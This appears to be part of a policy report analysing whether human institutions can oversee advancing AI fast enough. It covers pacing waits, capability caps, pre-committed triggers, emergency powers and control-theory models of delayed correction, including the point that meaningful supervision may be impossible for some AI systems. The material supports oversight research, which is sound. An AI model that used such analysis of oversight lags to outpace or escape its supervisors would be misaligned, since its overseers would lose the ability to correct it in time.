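Suppose a new model has a fault that does no harm until the company uses the model to build the next one, after which the problem doubles every three months. The overseer starts examining the model on the day training ends. The table shows how much the problem has grown by the time the overseer decides what to do, counting a month as 30 days.

| Recognition and decision lags together | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait | When the decision comes, with a 90-day wait |
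|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | No growth | 2 months before the wait ends |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 1.8-fold | No growth | Just as the wait ends |
| 9 months | 8-fold | 7.2-fold | 4-fold | 6 months after the wait ends |

The overseer with a one-month lag gains the most useful time, because two months remain to carry out the decision. That is enough time to repair or withdraw a model but not to pass a law.

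With a three-month lag, the overseer reaches a decision on the last day of the wait and has no time to act on it, so even a small further delay lets the problem start growing. With a nine-month lag, the overseer avoids one doubling but still faces a problem four times its original size. A longer wait would help, as would giving evaluators access before training ends so that they can start recognising problems earlier. Amodei's plan includes both.

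The wait applies only to using a new model to improve later ones. A company could still sell the model during those 90 days, so the wait gives no extra time to an overseer worried about fraud or cyberattacks by customers.

Research also continues during the wait, because staff can keep using the previous model. The Straits Times reports that METR found AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. At that rate, 90 days without any AI help would set progress back by only about 45 days, and withholding just the newest model would set it back by less.

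Repeated waits add up, however, and they matter more as AI does more of the research. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that superintelligence would arrive about four months later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. These forecasts are uncertain, but the delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

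### Who objects to pacing, and why

Some critics think the plans are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, because making superintelligence safe may take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Their disagreement depends largely on how long the safety work will take and whether China would agree to a deal.

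David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects from the opposite side. In September he challenged the idea that companies need the government's approval to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He suspected that the alarm served the largest companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He called Amodei's November plan *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*).

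Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law, since Anthropic has just done so. But Anthropic chose a waiting period of 14 days, while its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 for everyone, which suggests that a company acting alone will slow down less than it thinks wise. The charge of regulatory capture is less plausible for the waiting period, which would mostly restrain the leading companies, than for compulsory audits and risk assessments, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

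Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports pacing but doubts OpenAI's proposed yardstick, *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. It is measured after *pretraining*, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, and before later stages. Companies usually report its logarithm, called *loss*. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is like going from choosing between 2.7 equally likely options to choosing between 2.1.

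Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's case for using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds with Anthropic's own figures and agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss in Kaplan's figures, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan expects that if companies capped loss alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so their figures aren't comparable.

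Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence of how much progress a cap would miss. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Halving the speed would still double the time an overseer has, so Kaplan's objection is a strong reason to add other measures but a weaker reason to discard the cap.

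For now, Lifland would cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research instead of setting capability thresholds. This cap doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, but research could still speed up as companies found ways to do more with the same chips.

### Writing the response down beforehand

Deciding in advance shortens the overseer's delay without slowing the system. For example, a written rule for disconnecting the router could have let Knight Capital's staff act much sooner.

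Governments use such rules in economic policy. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households automatically whenever the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. Her rule would have triggered in the first half of 2008, months before economists officially declared the recession, though Congress passed its first stimulus even earlier. In July 2024 unemployment crossed the same threshold, but no recession followed. Sahm explained that immigration had brought in more people looking for work, which raised the rate without the usual collapse in demand for workers. Automatic payments would have added spending the economy didn't need.

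A trigger can also fail in a situation its designers did not expect. Since 1970 an American programme has paid extra weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high and well above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer much above its recent level, and states were about to lose the extra weeks while jobs were still scarce. In December 2010 Congress let states compare current unemployment with the previous three years instead.

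Changing a rule is sometimes sensible, but politicians can also abandon a rule because it has become inconvenient. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which ordered automatic spending cuts if the deficit missed a series of falling targets. The original target for 1990 was $36 billion, which Congress raised to $100 billion in 1987. The actual deficit for 1990 was $221 billion, and Congress replaced the system that year.

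AI companies' safety frameworks contain similar triggers, which link a level of capability to the safeguards it requires. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its policy allowed it to act without first settling that difficult scientific question. This shortens the decision lag considerably, but it sometimes restricts a model that was safe.

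Competition puts these promises under pressure too. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back training whenever its safety measures were inadequate, and Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. A written trigger therefore saves time only if the organisation still intends to obey it when its conditions are met. Outside enforcement would help. So would a limit on every competitor, which is the best argument for the shared limits that Altman and Brockman want.

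Emergency powers let a government prepare for cases it can't describe in detail. A legislature decides in advance who may act and for how long, without specifying the response. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. Most of its temporary powers were due to expire after two years, and the House of Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep them. The expiry date protects against a hasty correction that outlasts the problem, because the powers end unless someone renews them.

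But renewal can become routine. The Commons approved the first six-month renewal by 330 votes to 24, and American presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Legislators can make renewal harder by requiring fresh evidence each time, or by letting members renew some powers and drop others.

The same arrangement could work for the power to block AI models. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions, and Lifland expects disputes about the evidence whatever the process. If an agency had to settle those disputes before acting, most of the decision lag would return. The agency could instead be allowed to block a model immediately on limited evidence, with the block lapsing after, say, 90 days unless the agency justified it through the full process. A mistaken block would then delay a company by three months, but if the agency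 needed nine months to decide, the block would lapse six months before it finished.

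## Checking whether the control model fits human institutions

The limits on KL, the strength of correction times the total delay, assume that the overseer follows a fixed rule, that the delay is fairly constant, that errors are small enough for effects to stay proportional to their causes, and that the supervised system doesn't anticipate corrections. Engineers can usually check these assumptions for a machine. Among human institutions, an agency that blocks an AI model for 90 days and then reconsiders behaves somewhat like the overseer in the earlier equations, but a legislature that passes one AI law in a decade hardly does.

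### Testing the assumptions

Some regulators follow a fixed rule. In the EU's carbon market, companies need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU withholds allowances from auctions when too many are in circulation. Under rules adopted in 2023, if the number in circulation at the end of a year is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the EU withholds the whole excess over 833 million during the 12 months from the following September. The strength of correction is therefore 1 per year. The year-end figure is 14 months old on average while the EU acts on it, so KL is about 1.17. At that value, the simple equation predicts an overshoot of two-thirds of the original error.

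Working through the dates gives the same answer. Suppose the number of allowances in circulation is 200 million above the threshold, and nothing except the withholding changes it. By the end of the next year, the EU has withheld only a third of the excess, so the number is still 133 million too high and triggers a second round. When both rounds are complete, the number is 133 million below the threshold. In practice, companies adjust their buying and emissions, so the real overshoot could be quite different. Legislators have also changed the rule more than once.

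No such rule connects the number of AI incidents to the strictness of a law. California's governor vetoed one bill on frontier AI and signed another a year later. People subject to a law can change tactics too. Simandan (2021), in *Iterative lagged asymmetric responses in strategic management and long-range planning*, argues that a business should expect its rivals to answer a move with a series of countermoves, different in kind and unknown in timing. A company facing a new rule might similarly comply, sue, lobby or move its work abroad, and its first response may be of little use in predicting the next.

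Delays also vary too much for a single value of L. California's SB 53 took 12 months from proposal to effect, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models took 51. The strongest correction that avoids overshoot at a 12-month delay is 0.37 per year. At 51 months, the same strength gives a KL of 1.56, just below the point where swings stop dying away. Legislatures can move much faster when a problem is alarming enough, as Britain's did with the Coronavirus Act, so the delay partly depends on the size of the error.

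The size of the response often isn't proportional to the error either. After the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, the US Congress debated accounting reform for months. The telecoms company WorldCom disclosed its own huge accounting fraud on 25 June 2002, and the president signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks later. A legislature like this barely responds to a growing problem until it loses patience, then responds very strongly. An estimate of its response strength based on quiet years would be much too low for the year of the scandal.

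Anticipation is the clearest difference between people and most machines. Companies read bills before they become law, and investors acted on the European Central Bank's promise before it had bought any bonds. Anticipation can stabilise a system or destabilise it, so an overseer can't assume that the control model overstates the risk of instability.

The equations also assume that correcting the system doesn't distort the readings. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, mention predictive policing, where feedback can hide errors. If police patrol mostly where they have recorded the most crime, they will find more crime there and keep going back. An AI regulator that punished companies for the incidents they reported, by contrast, might see the count fall because companies had stopped reporting.

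### A simulated population that reacts to late punishment

A model has to let people respond to punishment before it can represent much of this. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a population in which each agent either conforms or acts in a way that the institution tries to discourage, which Itkin calls radical. The share of radical agents, x, changes according to

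rate of change of x at time t = x × (1 − x) × [a − C × p(x at time t − Δ)]

Here a is an agent's gain from being radical, C is the penalty if it is punished, Δ is the institution's delay, and p is the chance of punishment, which depends on the value of x a time Δ earlier. Radical behaviour spreads when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, C × p. The factor x × (1 − x) makes change slow when nearly all agents behave alike.

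The chance of punishment, p, follows an S-shaped curve. It is low while few agents are radical, rises around a threshold and levels off near 1. The parameter k sets how sharply it rises. The population can be in equilibrium when p = a ÷ C, where a is the gain from being radical and C is the size of the punishment, because the gain then equals the expected punishment.

Without delay, this resting point is stable. With delay, small departures from it follow the simple equation from the earlier section, so the limit of π/2 applies again. Writing x* for the share of radical agents at rest, the delay at which swings stop dying away is

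critical delay = π ÷ [2 × k × a × (1 − a ÷ C) × x* × (1 − x*)]

Itkin's worked example sets a to 2, C to 7, k to 10 and the threshold to 0.72. The resting share is then 63% and the critical delay is 0.47 units of time. Doubling k to 20 reduces the critical delay to 0.25, and halving k to 5 raises it to 0.88. An institution that tolerates a problem up to a threshold and then cracks down hard can therefore handle much less delay than one whose response rises gradually.

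Itkin proved that for any S-shaped curve of this kind, the swings just beyond the critical delay settle into a steady cycle, which starts small and widens as the delay increases. In the simple equation, they grow for ever. That equation can therefore show when such an institution becomes unstable, but not how large the swings will be.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities. At each step, every agent chose to be loyal, moderate or radical. More radical choices brought a larger benefit, but also a larger penalty if the institution punished them. The institution measured the average level of activity, giving more weight to agents that were easier to see, and set the chance of punishment using a measurement Δ steps old.

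Some populations ignored the institution and chose at random with fixed probabilities. Others had no memory and reacted immediately to the latest alarm level. A third kind used *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each choice has brought in each situation. Each figure below comes from 50 runs of 500 steps.

| Delay in steps | Runaway, fixed agents | Runaway, agents that react at once | Runaway, learning agents |
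|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

"Runaway" is a misleading term here. A run counts as runaway if the share of radical agents rises above 40% at any point in its second half. The average share over that half never exceeded 30%, so these were large swings within limits. The percentage of runaway runs also depends on the threshold Itkin chose. For agents that react at once, at a delay of 20 steps, it would be 100% with a threshold of 30% and 64% with a threshold of 50%. The ranking of the three kinds of agent did not change with the threshold, and it also held in a more densely connected population.

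Agents without memory became more radical as soon as the alarm fell. The alarm lagged behind events, so punishment came only after many others had done the same. Learning agents remembered earlier punishments and took less advantage of periods when the alarm was low. Itkin concludes that learning softens the effect of delay and that the real danger is reacting without memory. But only about 42% of the learning agents' runs were stable even without delay.

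The fixed agents never swung because punishment had no effect on them, which would also make them impossible to regulate.

Sharper responses led to more runaways in the simulation too. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the runaway rate rose from 16% at k = 3 to 64% at k = 40. The largest jump was from 28% at k = 7 to 52% at k = 10. The simulation did not show the clean tipping point the equation predicts, and Itkin warns that a real institution could mistake the gradual worsening for normal fluctuation.

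Itkin also replaced the fixed regulator with one that learned how much force to use from the same delayed information. At a delay of six steps, the runaway rate fell from 32% to 20%, while the rate of smaller oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. Itkin suggests that replacing runaways with smaller oscillations may be the best that any regulator with the same delay can do. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the two regulators could be due to chance. The learning regulator was also rewarded for keeping the number of radical agents low and using little force, not directly for preventing swings. The Smith predictor shows that a controller with a good model of the system can do much better with delayed readings.

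The simulation is also limited as a model of law because the chance of punishment for what an agent does now depends on an earlier alarm level. An agent that is radical while the alarm is low is therefore never punished for it. This resembles a tax authority that audits whichever industry looked worst last year, but courts can punish a company years later for the act itself.

### Delays that do no harm

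Delay doesn't destabilise every model of this kind. Itkin cites Iijima (2012), who identified a class of stepwise models in which a mixed population stays stable whatever the delay.

Alboszta and Miękisz (2004) show in *Stability of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Discrete Replicator Dynamics with Time Delay* that whether a delay destabilises a population can depend on how it enters the model. They studied games with two strategies, each of which does better when it is rare, so the population tends towards a mixture. In one version, players imitate whichever strategy did better some time ago, and the mixture is stable for short delays but oscillates for long ones. In the other, successful players have more offspring, who join the game only after a delay, and the mixture is stable however long the delay is.

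Their proof shows why. In the second version, each step moves the present population part of the way towards a point between its old mixture and the balanced one. That point is never beyond the balanced mixture, so old information can slow the approach but can't make the population swing ever wider. In the first version, the old error keeps pushing the population in the same direction after it has passed the balanced mixture.

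Regulation has rough counterparts to both. Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year and the right level is 50. A fixed limit of 50 gives the factory a reason to cut to that level and stop, even if the regulator's measurements are two years old. If the regulator instead cuts the factory's permit by 10 tonnes every year until the published figures reach 50, and those figures are two years old, the permit will fall to 30. The fixed limit is safer only if someone knows that 50 is the right level.

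Other models also give mixed results. Iijima's earlier paper, *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability* (2011), studies games where it pays to do the opposite of what others do. A small probability of acting on old information can stabilise the population, while a large one can destabilise it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary games with two species and delayed reciprocity*, found that delayed interactions between two species only slowed their approach to balance, but delayed interactions within a species led to oscillation. An overseer therefore needs to know which interactions are delayed and by how much.

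### The argument that institutions have fallen behind

In his 1973 Massey Lectures on Canadian radio, Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of applying control theory to management, argued more broadly that institutions had become unstable. He had recently worked on Cybersyn, a project to manage Chilean industry with rapid reports from factories, which ended with the military coup. Solving for Pattern's *Stafford Beer* (2013) summarises the first lecture. Beer called the time an institution needs to settle after a disturbance its *relaxation time*. He argued that institutions had been set up when disturbances were fewer and less varied, and had since added so many restrictions that they had become rigid. With disturbances also more frequent, institutions no longer had time to settle between them.

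Frequent shocks alone don't make an institution unstable in the engineering sense. Suppose each shock adds one unit of trouble, and each year the institution removes half of whatever trouble remains. The level just after each shock climbs towards 2 units with one shock a year, and towards about 6.3 with four. The higher level could be intolerable, but the system is still stable because the trouble levels off.

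Beer's conclusion is more convincing for an institution with a fixed capacity. If an agency can close 10 cases a month and 12 arrive, its backlog grows by two every month. If the government responds by adding procedures, as Beer said institutions do, the agency may close fewer cases and the backlog may grow faster. His remedy was better information for both citizens and governments, so he didn't regard slowness as inevitable.

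The sociologist Hartmut Rosa is more pessimistic about democracy. In *Social Acceleration* (2005), he argues that technology and markets keep speeding up, but democratic decisions can't speed up to match because people need time to organise, hear one another and reach agreement. This takes longer as societies become more diverse. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman describes how constitutions traditionally expect legislatures to deliberate slowly about general rules for the future, and executives to act quickly. When events speed up, power tends to move to the executive.

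Britain's Coronavirus Act shows that democracies can act quickly, but Parliament did so by giving ministers broad powers, which supports Scheuerman's argument. Legislatures are slowest when people disagree about what to do, and deliberation exists to work through that disagreement.

### The case for taking time

Waiting can improve a decision by filtering out noise. Suppose AI products cause an average of 100 serious incidents a quarter, at random and independently of one another. The quarterly count will exceed 110 by chance about one quarter in seven, but the average of four quarters will exceed 110 only about 2% of the time. If the true rate jumps to 130, a regulator who watches each quarter's count will probably notice in the first quarter, and one who watches the four-quarter average will probably notice in the second. Having fewer false alarms is worth that extra quarter's delay if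 the rate stays at 130, but not if it doubles every quarter.

A long procedure doesn't automatically bring this benefit. If a committee holds a bill for a year and then votes on the original figures, it has filtered out nothing. Deliberation helps when people use the time to gather evidence, or to discover that the proposed correction would make the problem worse, as Knight Capital's repair did.

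Law can also prevent harm without anyone responding quickly, because people change their behaviour in advance. Suppose a company could gain $10 million by breaking a rule, with a 50% chance of a $30 million fine three years later. If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, the expected fine of $15 million is worth $11.3 million today, which is enough to deter it. At 20% a year, the expected fine is worth only $8.7 million, less than the gain. The court's delay weakens deterrence here but doesn't cause oscillation.

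If agents expect their punishment to depend on how many are breaking the rule now, this kind of deterrence would replace the past share of radical agents in Itkin's equation with the present share. The resting point would then be stable, as it is without delay. This is probably the most important reason not to apply the delay limits directly to courts.

There is little evidence on how much delay matters to deterrence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review found that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the sentence does, but researchers have studied the speed of punishment much less. Deterrence also depends on the company still existing and being able to pay when the fine is due. A company has less reason to fear a fine if it expects to go bankrupt or if its mistake could cause more damage than it could pay for.

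Regulators can use technology to shorten some of their lags. American regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the 2010 Flash Crash. In 2013 the SEC introduced MIDAS, a system that collects about a billion trading records a day, so its staff no longer have to assemble such data from scratch. AI could similarly speed up work on incident reports, logs and draft rules.

But other people have the same tools. The US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one student had submitted using software. Faster analysis also does little about political disagreement. Reading incident reports faster would not have changed how California's governor judged the bill he vetoed.

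### Which institutions have to be fast

Part of the disagreement about slow institutions comes from treating all supervision as one job. Manheim and Homewood divide it into control and oversight, using "oversight" more narrowly than this report has so far. *Control* is operational and works beforehand or in real time, for example by limiting what a system can do or by letting a person stop it. *Oversight* either works through management and policy or takes place after the event. It finds failures, repairs damage and gives people reasons to prevent further failures. Oversight can prevent a failure directly only if it leads to some form of control.

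Real-time control has to act before harm occurs, but oversight after the event depends much more on whether someone can detect the failure and reverse or repair the damage. For example, a bank that discovers a fraudulent payment may still be able to cancel it the next day.

| Task | Kind of supervision | What sets the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty trading system | Real-time control | How soon serious losses occur |
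| Testing a model before release | Preventive oversight | None, if the release waits for the result |
| Reversing a fraudulent payment | Oversight that repairs harm | When the bank can no longer recover the money |
| Fining a company | Oversight through incentives | When the delay makes the fine too weak to deter |
| Rewriting the rules | Oversight at the level of policy | When changes in the system make the old rules ineffective |

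Only the first task needs someone or something ready to act within minutes or less. A legislature doesn't need to disconnect a trading system itself, but it must make sure beforehand that somebody can. The complaint that democracy is too slow for AI is therefore strongest when no one has arranged this, or when the rules go out of date faster than lawmakers can revise them.

Rules can go out of date because people use a system differently, even if the system hasn't changed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take over. The plan stops working if the car starts to carry children on their own. The company should notice the change and review its plan before the new use begins, without waiting for a legislature to act.

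Arranging fast control in advance also has limits. Designers can automate a fuel injector because they know the conditions it will operate in. Specifying every dangerous action a general AI system could take is much harder, and later oversight can't make up for a missed one if the harm is irreversible. Manheim and Homewood conclude that meaningful supervision may be impossible for some systems. In those cases, a faster regulator wouldn't solve the problem, and the choice is whether to deploy the system at all.

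### When to use the numbers

An overseer can judge how far to rely on the control model by how often the institution makes corrections and how well the feedback loop has been measured.

| How to use the model | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| For numbers | The institution repeats a known rule, the delay and strength are measured, and the model matches past behaviour | The bank's fraud team, after checking the model against earlier faults |
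| For direction only | The institution corrects repeatedly, but its strength or delay is uncertain, or people adapt to it | An agency that revises its testing rules every year or two |
| Not at all | The institution acts once, or people respond mainly to what they expect it to do | A single law that companies obey before it takes effect |

The EU's carbon rule falls between the first two rows. Its dates and strength are known, so the predicted overshoot is a useful warning, but companies' reactions make the exact figure unreliable.

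For an agency in the second row, the model supports shortening the delay, avoiding sudden crackdowns and counting corrections that haven't taken effect yet. The agency can't use it to conclude that a delay of 11 months is safe and one of 13 months is not. If the main danger is one irreversible failure, the overseer should compare the time until harm with the time needed to stop it, which doesn't require a loop equation.
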